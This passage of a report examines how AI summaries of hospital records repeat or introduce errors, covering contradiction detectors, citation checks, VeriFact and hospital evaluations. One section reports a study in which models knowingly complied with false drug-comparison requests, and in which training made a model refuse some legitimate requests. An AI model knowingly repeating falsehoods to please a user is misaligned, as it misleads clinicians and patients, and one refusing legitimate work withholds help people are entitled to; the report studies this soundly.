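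A doctor who asks for a patient's current drugs may get a list that follows one of two conflicting records without mentioning the conflict. Explicitly telling the model to look for conflicts helps. Östling and Kurfalı cite work by Lovering and colleagues (2025), in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to search for them. But when the models searched for contradictions that occurred naturally in documents, only about half of those they reported were real.

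False alarms matter more when contradictions are rare. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o correctly flagged 79% of documents that contradicted themselves and wrongly flagged 30% of those that did not. At these rates, if one document in ten contradicted itself, only about 23% of GPT-4o's flags would be correct.

Some conflicts depend on circumstances. For example, two treatment guidelines may conflict only when a patient has both of the diseases they cover. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.1 found only 8% to 18% of conflicts between guideline recommendations. The models tended to classify conflicting pairs as merely related or neutral.

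Whether two statements in a chart contradict each other depends mostly on timing. "Continue heparin" on day 2 and "heparin stopped" on day 3 are both correct, because the treatment changed. A checker that flagged every such pair would give doctors too many alerts about ordinary care. It has to determine whether two statements describe the same time, but a line pasted from an older note carries the newer note's date.

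### Checking notes against structured data

Orders and test results have their own dates, which makes them useful for checking notes. *EHRCon* (2024) was an early benchmark for this kind of check. In one example, a note gives a heart rate of 167 on 2 February, but the table dates that reading 6 February.

In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a harder benchmark from 105 hospital notes. It includes statements that need interpretation, such as a diagnosis of anaemia that a checker must compare with haemoglobin results. Annotators compared 8,042 items in the notes with 14 tables and labelled 2,195 of them (27%) inconsistent. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the tables had no evidence for the statement, which may still have been true, so the 27% is not an error rate for the notes.

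Kwon and colleagues also developed EHR-Inspector, a system that uses a language model to make these comparisons:

1. The model divides the note into sections by topic. It also finds key dates in the whole note, so that it can convert a phrase such as "postoperative day 3" into a date.
2. It extracts items that the tables could contain. It first looks for items already recorded for this patient, then searches a wider list of more than 14,000 by group and subgroup. The wider search can catch a drug that appears in the note but not in the patient's tables.
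3. It labels each item as past, active or planned, and keeps only the active ones.
4. It searches the tables for relevant entries, using tools that can select a time period or a range of values.
5. It labels each item consistent or inconsistent. It keeps recent evidence in a temporary store, so that it need not repeat the search for related items.

The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Flash under the more lenient of two scoring methods, which accepts clinically reasonable differences from the annotators' answers. Recall is the share of the annotators' items that the system found and labelled correctly, and precision is the share of the system's items that it labelled correctly. The last column, calculated from the full benchmark, shows the share of items that the annotators considered consistent.

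| Type of note | Recall | Precision | Items that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 77.4% | 71.7% | 58.4% |
| Physicians' notes | 79.6% | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| Nurses' notes | 72.5% | 71.6% | 83.2% |

An earlier system, CheckEHR, had a recall of only 28% to 49% with the same model. Both measures give credit for consistent items as well as errors, so a program that found every item in the physicians' notes and called them all consistent would score about 84% on both without catching any errors. Finding the items is difficult, so EHR-Inspector's recall of 79.6% is still an achievement, but it does not mean that the system catches 79.6% of errors. Its most common failure was to stop searching before it had enough evidence.

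EHR-Inspector's design also leaves out some important errors. The tables mainly cover the current hospital stay, so Kwon and colleagues excluded past medical history, family history and future plans. That was reasonable, because precision on their validation notes fell from 72.3% to 62.9% without the filter for past and planned items. But the filter would also exclude the false "PE" in a patient's past history and the heparin that Hersh's patient was supposed to receive. Even "continue heparin" might count as a plan, and then the system would never compare it with the orders.

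When a note and a table disagree, the table may be wrong. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of cancer patients' notes, found that about 7.5% of the routinely recorded values in its test set did not match a manual review. A checker can report such a conflict, but to resolve it, someone may have to ask the patient or the prescriber.

### Knowing that something is false and saying so

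A model may repeat a false statement because it lacks the information to recognize the error, or it may have that information and repeat the statement anyway. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by using drugs with both a brand name and a generic name. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs, such as asking the models to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug.

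GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Lack of knowledge cannot explain their compliance. When told they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When also given a hint to recall the facts about the drugs, both models rejected 47 and correctly explained that the names referred to the same drug. Given the same permission and hint, Llama 3 8B refused 33 requests without giving the correct reason.

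These models are now old, and summarising differs from the task Chen and colleagues set. They asked models to write new false text, whereas a summariser has a legitimate reason to report what a document contains, even if it should also warn the reader. Still, the results suggest that a model could repeat an absurd dose that it would recognise as absurd if asked. A different prompt might fix that, but it would not fix an outdated heparin entry in notes that don't include drug orders.

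Training can also make a model more willing to object. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 300 illogical requests with clear refusals, then tested it on requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. It refused all 100 illogical requests, up from 12 before the training, and gave the correct reason when refusing 79 of them. But it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and Llama 3 8B, given the same training, complied with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. If a hospital summariser objected to correct records as often, doctors would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

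## What does a citation to the source prove?

Even if neither a model nor a checking program can tell that a record is wrong, a reader may find the error if the summary shows where each claim came from. Attribution makes this possible by linking each claim to a passage that supposedly supports it. But a citation can be sound in one respect and useless in another, so it helps to ask four questions about it:

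- Does the cited passage exist?
- Does it support the claim?
- Did the model use it to produce the claim?
- Is it true?

Suppose a summary states that a patient is on heparin and cites the day 7 note. The note does contain "continue heparin", and the model may well have relied on it, but the drug was stopped on day 3. Researchers have often measured whether cited passages exist and support the claims, and have begun to measure whether models rely on them, but they rarely check whether the passages are true.

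### Does the passage exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web addresses cited by ten AI models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. They found that 3% to 13% of the addresses, depending on the system, did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When three models could use a link checker before finishing their answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell to below 1% for each model, from as high as 16% for GPT-5.1. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, but most of those sampled were real pages.

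Citations to a patient's chart are easier to check, because software can search a fixed set of notes for the exact words of a quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a genuine quotation for all 612 of its claims, and Claude Opus 5 did so for about 98% of 658. The older GPT-4.1 mini did so for 34% to 63%, depending on how far the quotation was allowed to be from the claim. Invented quotations are therefore becoming less of a problem, but "continue heparin" would still pass this check because those words are in the notes.

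### Does the passage support the claim?

Most attribution research concerns support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, introduced a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, under which annotators judge whether a source supports a model's statement. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, popularised citation recall, the share of statements that their citations support, and citation precision, the share of citations that are correct. In the same year, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited commercial AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, as *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts.

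Newer models still cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations where the page supported the specific claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

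These shares may be too low. The scoring program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them. The model judge also counted every uncertain case as a failure.

A yes-or-no score can hide partial support, which is common. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical sources and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A different model judge put the last figure at 10.6%. In a chart like the one for Hersh's patient, a note of a plan to give heparin only partly supports the claim that the patient received it.

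### Did the model use the passage?

A passage can support a claim without having influenced it. A model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer first and then cite any retrieved document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A summary can be faithful in the usual sense without meeting the causal condition.

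Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. They planted words from a model's answer in a passage the model had not cited for that claim, to see whether the citation would move there. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with smaller models and added a control. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

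The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

effect of planting = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

For Qwen2.5 7B, the effect was 9 to 15 percentage points on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3 points on a set based on other web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model had cited all of these passages before planting, so the fact that it cited 79% to 90% of them afterwards is not evidence of severe post-rationalisation.

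Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation that moves to a passage with planted words isn't clearly wrong, because the passage now contains those words. Copying creates the same ambiguity in a chart, where many notes can contain the same line. If planting four words in a passage can make a model cite it, pasting in a paragraph probably can too. The cited note may then be neither the original nor the one the model relied on.

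In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models rely on the retrieved passages. They changed a value, such as a year, throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the new value had used the passages, and one that gave the old value had answered from memory. Six open models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be classified, and the four largest included citations in 89% to 100% of these answers.

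Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether the cited passage supports the answer cannot expose such citations, because the model chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. Their own support check did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence for the argument because the cited passages did conflict with the answers. They had removed the old value from every passage, and the checking program failed to detect the conflict. The argument is sounder for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, leaving no conflict to detect.

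Experiments on a model's internal activity also suggest that citing is partly separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions with relevant and irrelevant documents, then swapped parts of its internal activity between runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in it. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. A 20% amplification of the components that promoted citation produced over 90% of the missing citations and barely changed the accuracy of the answers.

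Memory is a smaller concern with a patient's chart, because the model has to get the facts from the notes. Finding out which of several copies the model used is harder. A common method is to remove one document and see whether the answer changes. But if a tester removes the day 7 note, the model can still read "continue heparin" in the day 6 note, so no single note would seem to matter. The tester would have to remove all the copies together.

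### How VeriFact checks a summary

Medical researchers have built checkers that compare each claim in a summary with the whole chart, whether or not the summary contains citations. A prominent one is VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built around the open model Llama 3.1 70B. It works as follows:

1. The model breaks the summary into single claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease."
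2. It breaks the patient's notes into statements in the same way and stores each with its date, the type of note and the type of author.
3. For each claim, a search retrieves the most relevant statements, up to 50 in the best version.
4. The model compares the claim with these statements and returns a verdict with an explanation. The verdict is Supported, Not Supported (the notes contradict the claim or support only part of it) or Not Addressed (the notes do not mention it).

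In one example, a summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock. According to the notes, doctors had inserted it for a procedure, and VeriFact labeled the claim Not Supported.

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Doctors wrote some of the summaries, and Llama wrote the others. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority decided the label. Other physicians decided the labels for the 478 statements on which all three disagreed. The table shows the results for Llama's summaries.

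| Unit | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels | Agreement between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' best figure, 88.5%, and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for single claims. It is also easier to agree with a consensus than with another individual. If two clinicians each match the correct label 92% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree with each other only about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). The clinicians' 84.7% agreement on sentences is consistent with each being right about 92% of the time, much like VeriFact. The same calculation for single claims puts clinicians at about 94%, well above VeriFact's 88.8%. These estimates are rough because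 they treat every statement as equally difficult.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, partly because the doctors knew things not in the available notes. Its agreement was about 79% even with Not Supported and Not Addressed combined into one label.

### How reliable are the human labels?

Clinicians disagreed most about possible errors. When at least one of the three chose Not Supported, agreement was only 31% to 34%. This is partly due to how these statements were selected, since pairwise agreement is one-third whenever two clinicians agree and one disagrees. But these figures and the 478 three-way splits imply that all three clinicians chose Not Supported for only about 6% of these statements. The final labels for possible errors were often decided by a two-to-one vote.

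Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but *Averaging Bias* provides evidence that annotators are more lenient when they label whole summaries. Five model judges rated every sentence in the summaries from four benchmarks, and the researchers compared each summary's human label with its lowest and average sentence ratings. On two benchmarks, human labels followed the average more closely for all five judges. On the other two, they did so for three of the five. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence may therefore be labeled faithful.

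The researchers also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. In a sample of them, an annotator rechecked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged and found that 61 were unfaithful. A checker that catches such errors would score lower because it disagrees with the human labels. VeriFact's test largely avoids this problem because clinicians labelled one statement at a time, although a long sentence can still contain several claims.

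### When the chart is wrong

Even with better labels, we would not know whether the chart is right. Chung and colleagues describe the statements VeriFact extracts from a chart as "known truths about the patient", but they acknowledge that charts can contain misdiagnoses and outdated pasted text. They also acknowledge that VeriFact may retrieve an old error even after a doctor has corrected it in a newer note.

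VeriFact could approve a false summary and penalise an accurate one. In the heparin example, it would extract the claim "The patient is on heparin" and retrieve "continue heparin" from several days' notes. It would almost certainly return Supported, and might even mention that multiple entries agree, as it did for the claim about lung disease. The correct claim, "The patient is no longer on heparin", would probably come back Not Supported.

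If a note did record that the heparin had stopped, the search might retrieve it. But ordering the statements by date worked no better than ordering them by relevance, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the model may be insensitive to time. The drug orders could not help either, because VeriFact checked only notes in this study.

A checker that uses fixed logical and numerical rules instead of a model judge can have the same weakness. The one described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) achieved an F1 score of 0.86 on 3,786 statements, but it also uses the chart as the standard for what is true.

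*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, separates a claim's support from its truth. Its instructions require one verdict on whether the originally cited source supports the claim and another on whether all the supplied evidence does. A similar test for medical summaries could mark the heparin claim as supported by the day 7 note but contradicted by the drug orders.

### What would a better citation show?

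A link to the day 7 note gives the reader the nearest copy of the heparin line. A more useful citation would include four more pieces of information.

| Information | Heparin example |
|---|---|
| Original statement | "Continue heparin", in the day 1 note |
| Author and date | The doctor who wrote that note, on day 1 |
| Number of independent observations | One, because the notes from days 2 to 7 copied the line |
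| Contrary evidence | A doctor stopped the drug order on day 3 |

Software would have to trace the copies back to find the original, perhaps using the EHR's own records of copied text. Matching words alone may not be enough. *Beyond fabrication* describes a similar difficulty with papers written by AI research agents, where the same number can appear in many result entries and the hard part is finding the one a claim refers to.

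Counting observations still requires judgement after the software has set the copies aside. A nurse who sees the heparin running provides new evidence, but two doctors who each ask the patient about an old illness may get the same wrong answer.

A system looking for support will search for passages that resemble the claim, and can miss those that contradict it. It should therefore search separately for contrary evidence, such as stopped orders and phrases like "heparin held". If that search finds nothing, the citation should show which records it covered.

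*CiteEval* (2025) lets a rater replace a relevant citation if another source would be more helpful, or delete it if other citations already provide enough evidence. A rater could use these rules to replace a citation to a copy with one to the original, but would first need to know which source was the original.

The original can also be wrong. In the PSNet case of the mistaken "PE" entry, tracing the copies would have led back to the physician's error. But a reader who saw a single entry, with no scan showing a clot, would have had more reason to doubt the diagnosis than one who saw it repeated in many notes.

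### Why include citations at all?

Even an ordinary citation can help a reader find a source error quickly. A doctor who doubts the heparin claim can open the day 7 note and compare the line with the drug orders. Without the link, the doctor might have to search dozens of notes. NYU Langone's hospital summaries already include such links.

A citation also helps show where an error began. If the cited note does not contain the false claim, either the model introduced the error or it cited the wrong note. If the note does contain the claim, the record may need correcting, and the citation identifies at least one place to start.

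These benefits depend on readers checking more than the cited note. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports that doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described checking a model's references as a way to validate its answers, and that this gave them "a sense of security". *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations substantially more when each claim linked to a guideline. More trust may be reasonable when the source is a current guideline that experts have reviewed. But a doctor who opens the day 7 note will find the cited words there and may see no reason to check the drug orders.

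## What have hospital studies of AI summaries measured?

Hospital studies have mostly measured whether an AI summary matches the patient's chart and whether doctors find it useful. They show that summaries often omit or distort what the chart contains. None of the results below shows how often a summary repeated an error already in the chart. Doctors who review summaries usually check them against the same chart, so they can miss these errors.

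### Comparing summaries with the notes

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) studied 100 hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary, the document that explains the stay to the doctors who will treat the patient next. It used all the notes from the stay except those about the discharge. Two hospital doctors independently compared its narrative and the one by the patient's own physician with the notes it had used, without knowing which narrative was which.

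GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.91 errors per narrative and the physicians 1.82. Most of the difference came from omissions (1.75 compared with 0.86). The model also made more inaccurate statements (0.93 compared with 0.65). The physicians had slightly more hallucinations (0.31 compared with 0.23), but that difference could be due to chance. The reviewers thought neither version was likely to do much harm, and their average scores on a scale from 0 to 7 were 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the physicians.

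Hospital researchers usually call a claim a "hallucination" if it has no basis in the source and an "inaccuracy" if it conflicts with the source. This report has so far used "hallucination" more broadly, to cover both.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports a study of 100 emergency visits at UCSF. Of GPT-4's summaries, 33% were free of errors. Inaccuracies appeared in 10%, hallucinations in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%. The false statements were most common in the plan section, where a line such as "continue heparin" would normally appear.

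Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) studied AI summaries of consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The hallucination rate is per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with Kornblith's 42%, which is per summary. If a summary has 40 sentences and each independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 45% of summaries will contain at least one. The two studies' results may therefore be closer than they first appear.

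The findings on the severity of errors seem to conflict. Clinicians in the consultation study judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, whereas errors in the emergency summaries had an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7.

### Using software to count the errors

Comparing a summary with a whole chart takes a doctor a long time, so larger studies use a language model to check the summaries. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians question a language model about a patient's chart. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimated ChatEHR's error rate from 719 summaries that users requested between September and December 2025. They adapted VeriFact's method, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each 500-character piece of a summary with up to 200 similar pieces of the chart. Gemini then sorted the unsupported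 facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, and half had no more than one error of either kind. People who reviewed errors from an earlier pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and misread care plans.

Shah and colleagues check facts against the patient's record, which they treat as a "reliable knowledge source." They instruct the judge to count a fact as supported if the record explicitly states it and as unsupported if the record contradicts it. These instructions don't settle how to count a fact when the notes and the drug orders disagree.

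The summary might not reflect the drug orders at all, because users choose which parts of the chart ChatEHR reads. Only about a third of sessions included every available type of data. ChatEHR's standing instructions also tell the model to rely only on the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. This should reduce hallucinations, but it does little to make the model flag a doubtful entry.

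In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's summary tool at seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries and used a mean of 5.8% of the available notes. An automated detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 claims and marked 11.79% as hallucinated, or about seven per summary.

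Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts is too strong, partly because its account does not specify what the detector compared the claims with. If the detector used only the notes that the tool processed, some of the flagged claims could have support elsewhere in the chart. If it used the whole chart, more of them are likely to be the tool's own mistakes. In either case, the detector would probably miss a false statement that appeared in all the notes.

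The detector's validation was also small, covering 295 claims from only five summaries. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the claims and disagreed on nine. But at a hallucination rate of 11.79%, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 88%. About 35 of the claims would be hallucinations at that rate, so nine disagreements could be a lot by comparison.

A summary that uses 5.8% of the notes can still cover much more than 5.8% of the information, because a recent note often repeats much of what came before. But a narrow selection can hide a conflict, for example by including the day 7 note and omitting an earlier one that recorded the heparin stop.

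What a summary includes or how it is worded may also change with each attempt. When the tool regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who checks one version can't assume the next will be equally good.

### Asking doctors to judge the summaries

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much work drafts of the hospital course needed at NYU Langone, a health system in New York. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. An Epic tool, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, drafted it for 100 admissions. Residents read each chart for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each of two drafts, one by the tool and one by the patient's own clinicians, without being told which was which.

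The residents edited 31.5% of the average AI draft and 44.8% of the average clinician draft. Small and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing the number of single-character changes by the length of the longer version. This measures effort fairly well, but not the importance of a correction. For example, changing "on heparin" to "off heparin" in a draft of about average length (2,000 characters) takes two character changes, which is an edit of 0.1%.

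Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, again after ten minutes with the chart. They found the AI versions more complete but slightly more prone to "confabulations". On confabulations, they rated the clinicians' version better in 52 of 200 comparisons, the AI version better in 19, and the two equal in 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight.

This rating could miss errors in the source records, even though its definition required a hospital course to be free of "hallucinations or erroneous entries". The doctors were comparing two versions of the same stay, so if both wrongly stated that the patient was on heparin, the error would not affect the score. This could easily happen at NYU Langone, where clinicians update a running summary throughout the stay and are expected to tidy it by discharge.

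Some of the AI errors arose because the early models could not read a whole stay at once. As a workaround, which newer models don't need, the tool summarised each note, then each day, and then the differences between consecutive days. This often produced mistakes in chronology. If someone pasted "continue heparin" into a note the day after a doctor stopped the drug, a list of daily differences could make it look as though the patient had restarted it.

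In a pilot of MedAgentBrief, another Stanford tool, the doctors treating the patients judged the summaries. According to the medical information service epocrates, the tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of each patient's hospital stay, refine it and check it for hallucinations. It linked each statement to a note and emailed the draft overnight to the senior doctor in charge, who could use, edit or ignore it.

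The pilot covered 384 discharges in 2025, and doctors used the AI text in 219 of them. The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 of the 100 had no potential for harm even without editing. TechTarget reports that the researchers regard omissions as the biggest remaining obstacle.

These doctors knew their patients, so they could have recognised a false statement even if every note contained it. But they had probably written some of the notes themselves and may have believed the errors in them. The published categories also do not show whether an inaccuracy came from the notes or was introduced by the model. Doctors commented on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use, so the worst summaries may be missing from the results.

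### What happens when the chart is the reference standard?

The table compares the seven studies. The last column considers a false statement that was already in the chart and that the summary repeated.

| Study and tool | Sample | Reference standard | Main result | Would a source error have been noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*: GPT-4 Turbo | 100 hospital stays | Notes from the stay | 2.91 errors per AI narrative, 1.82 per physician narrative | Only if another note contradicted it |
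| Kornblith: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 100 emergency visits | The visit's record, judging by the error categories | Hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4 summaries | Probably not |
| Asgari and colleagues: 18 experimental set-ups | 12,999 sentences | The original consultation data | Hallucination rate of 1.47% | Not if the mistake was in those data |
| Shah and colleagues: ChatEHR | 719 summaries | The chart, as searched and judged by software | 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary | Only if the search found contrary evidence |
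| Bodanki and colleagues, as described by Yesil Science: Epic's tool | 706 summaries | An automated detector; its comparison text is unclear | 11.79% of claims flagged | Probably not if the notes agreed |
| Small and colleagues: an earlier Epic tool | 100 admissions | Senior doctors' comparison after ten minutes with the chart | Less editing but slightly more confabulations | Not if both versions repeated it |
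| Stanford pilot described by epocrates: MedAgentBrief | Feedback on 100 summaries | The treating doctor's judgement | Inaccuracies in 20, hallucinations in two | Possibly, but nobody counted source errors separately |

Several of these studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models would probably introduce fewer errors, but that would not correct errors already in the chart.

Using the chart as the reference standard makes sense for finding out what the model made up. It also lets researchers use old cases and gives every reviewer the same evidence. But the results are misleading if read as accuracy rates, because these studies mostly estimate the unsupported share, h + u in the formula for false claims, and don't measure e.

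Reviewers who have only the patient's notes can also mark a true statement as an error. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's heparin on day 3 but nobody records this in the notes. The doctor later correctly writes in the discharge summary that the heparin stopped on day 3, while a model writes that the patient is still on it. These reviewers will mark the doctor's statement as a hallucination and the model's as correct, so the model scores higher on this claim even though the doctor is right.

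Something similar may have happened in the UCSF discharge study. Its researchers suggest that the physicians' hallucinations could include new information that nobody had yet documented, and that some could be ordinary human mistakes in reconstructing events. We can't tell from the notes which explanation applies, so we don't know how many of the physicians' 0.31 hallucinations per narrative were false. VeriFact had the same difficulty with doctors' summaries.

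*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), which presents the Stanford tool and a way to evaluate it, acknowledges that the record VeriFact checks claims against can itself be noisy. But it focuses on missing and incorrect facts, so someone still has to decide which facts are true.

The problem can also arise outside medicine. The UK Home Office has trialled AI summaries of asylum interviews. Comparing a summary with the transcript could show that the model had left out a date or invented one. But if the interpreter had mistranslated an answer, the transcript and the summary would contain the same false statement. A caseworker would need the recording, another interpreter or the applicant to discover the mistake.

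### Can doctors catch the errors?

Hospitals generally expect a doctor to check an AI draft before signing it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in one children's emergency department that compared 58 AI-assisted discharge documents with 59 conventional ones. The trial recorded what doctors missed as well as what they changed.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only six of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded incorrectly. In total, they missed 20 of these 44 errors. In the trial's ratings, none of the discrepancies in the final medical records was seriously consequential. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well.

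A doctor who has just examined a child may immediately notice an invented symptom, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to overlook because it can fit the sentence. For example, "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism or physical examination. Many errors in the source records are just as plausible, and a summary that repeats them also matches the chart. The high editing rate is therefore poor evidence of safety, since a doctor can rewrite half a draft without correcting a dangerous statement in it.

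Small and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily, among several possible reasons why the edited AI versions contained more confabulations. Their study can't confirm this because the senior doctors rated only the edited versions, and the AI drafts may have started with more errors. Small and colleagues also acknowledge that three minutes of editing was very little, and a less hurried doctor might have caught more of the errors.

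In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), Small argues that users need to know what kinds of error AI makes and that it can persuade clinicians its output is correct. After the study, NYU Langone added links from each fact to its source note.

How much doctors say they trust a tool doesn't reliably show how well they check its output. In the survey by Bodanki and colleagues, 97.8% of clinicians found Epic's tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as scepticism, but it seems high given that a detector flagged almost one in eight of the tool's claims.

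In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians in a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by AI, without knowing which was which. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%. The AI summaries scored similarly for correctness but were less complete, which may explain some of the difference in trust.

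Feedback from everyday users is also limited because people can report only the errors they notice. About 5% of ChatEHR's users rated its responses, and 72.6% of their ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less as they get used to AI-generated text, and they recommend tracking how often people open the source documents.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries. Most of the feedback was positive, and the physicians complained more often about missing or confusing information than about hallucinations. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". A reviewer could find this error by checking the chart. But if a doctor had mistakenly typed "severe"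 in the chart and the summary had repeated it, the same check would have made the summary look correct.

The earlier example of 1,000 claims contained 20 false hallucinations and 49 repeated source errors. Suppose a doctor checks every claim against the notes and removes false hallucinations at the same rate as the emergency doctors removed unsupported additions, 18 out of 22. The doctor would remove about 16 of the 20 false hallucinations but none of the 49 source errors, because the notes support them. The number of false claims would fall only from 69 to about 53.

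To find errors in the source notes, a reviewer needs outside evidence, such as the drug orders or the patient's account. A doctor who treated the patient throughout the stay may remember stopping the heparin, but one who took over on day 6 may have learned about the drug from the same copied line that the model read.

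## What happens when AI-written notes become the source for later summaries?

When an AI-written note enters a patient's chart, it becomes part of the source for the next summary. Any false statement the first model invented is then a source error, and a later summary that repeats it is faithful to its source. In the formula for false claims, the same mistake counts towards h in the first document and towards e in any later summary that repeats it. The little experimental evidence available suggests that some of these statements reach later summaries and that ordinary quality scores don't detect them.

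AI-written notes often come from an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A doctor is supposed to correct the draft and sign it. A summary tool later reads the signed note with the rest of the chart, and if someone files that summary too, it becomes another source. Clinicians also spread errors by copying text, but a model usually rewords what it reads, so software that looks for pasted text could miss the repeated errors.

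### Errors that AI scribes put into records

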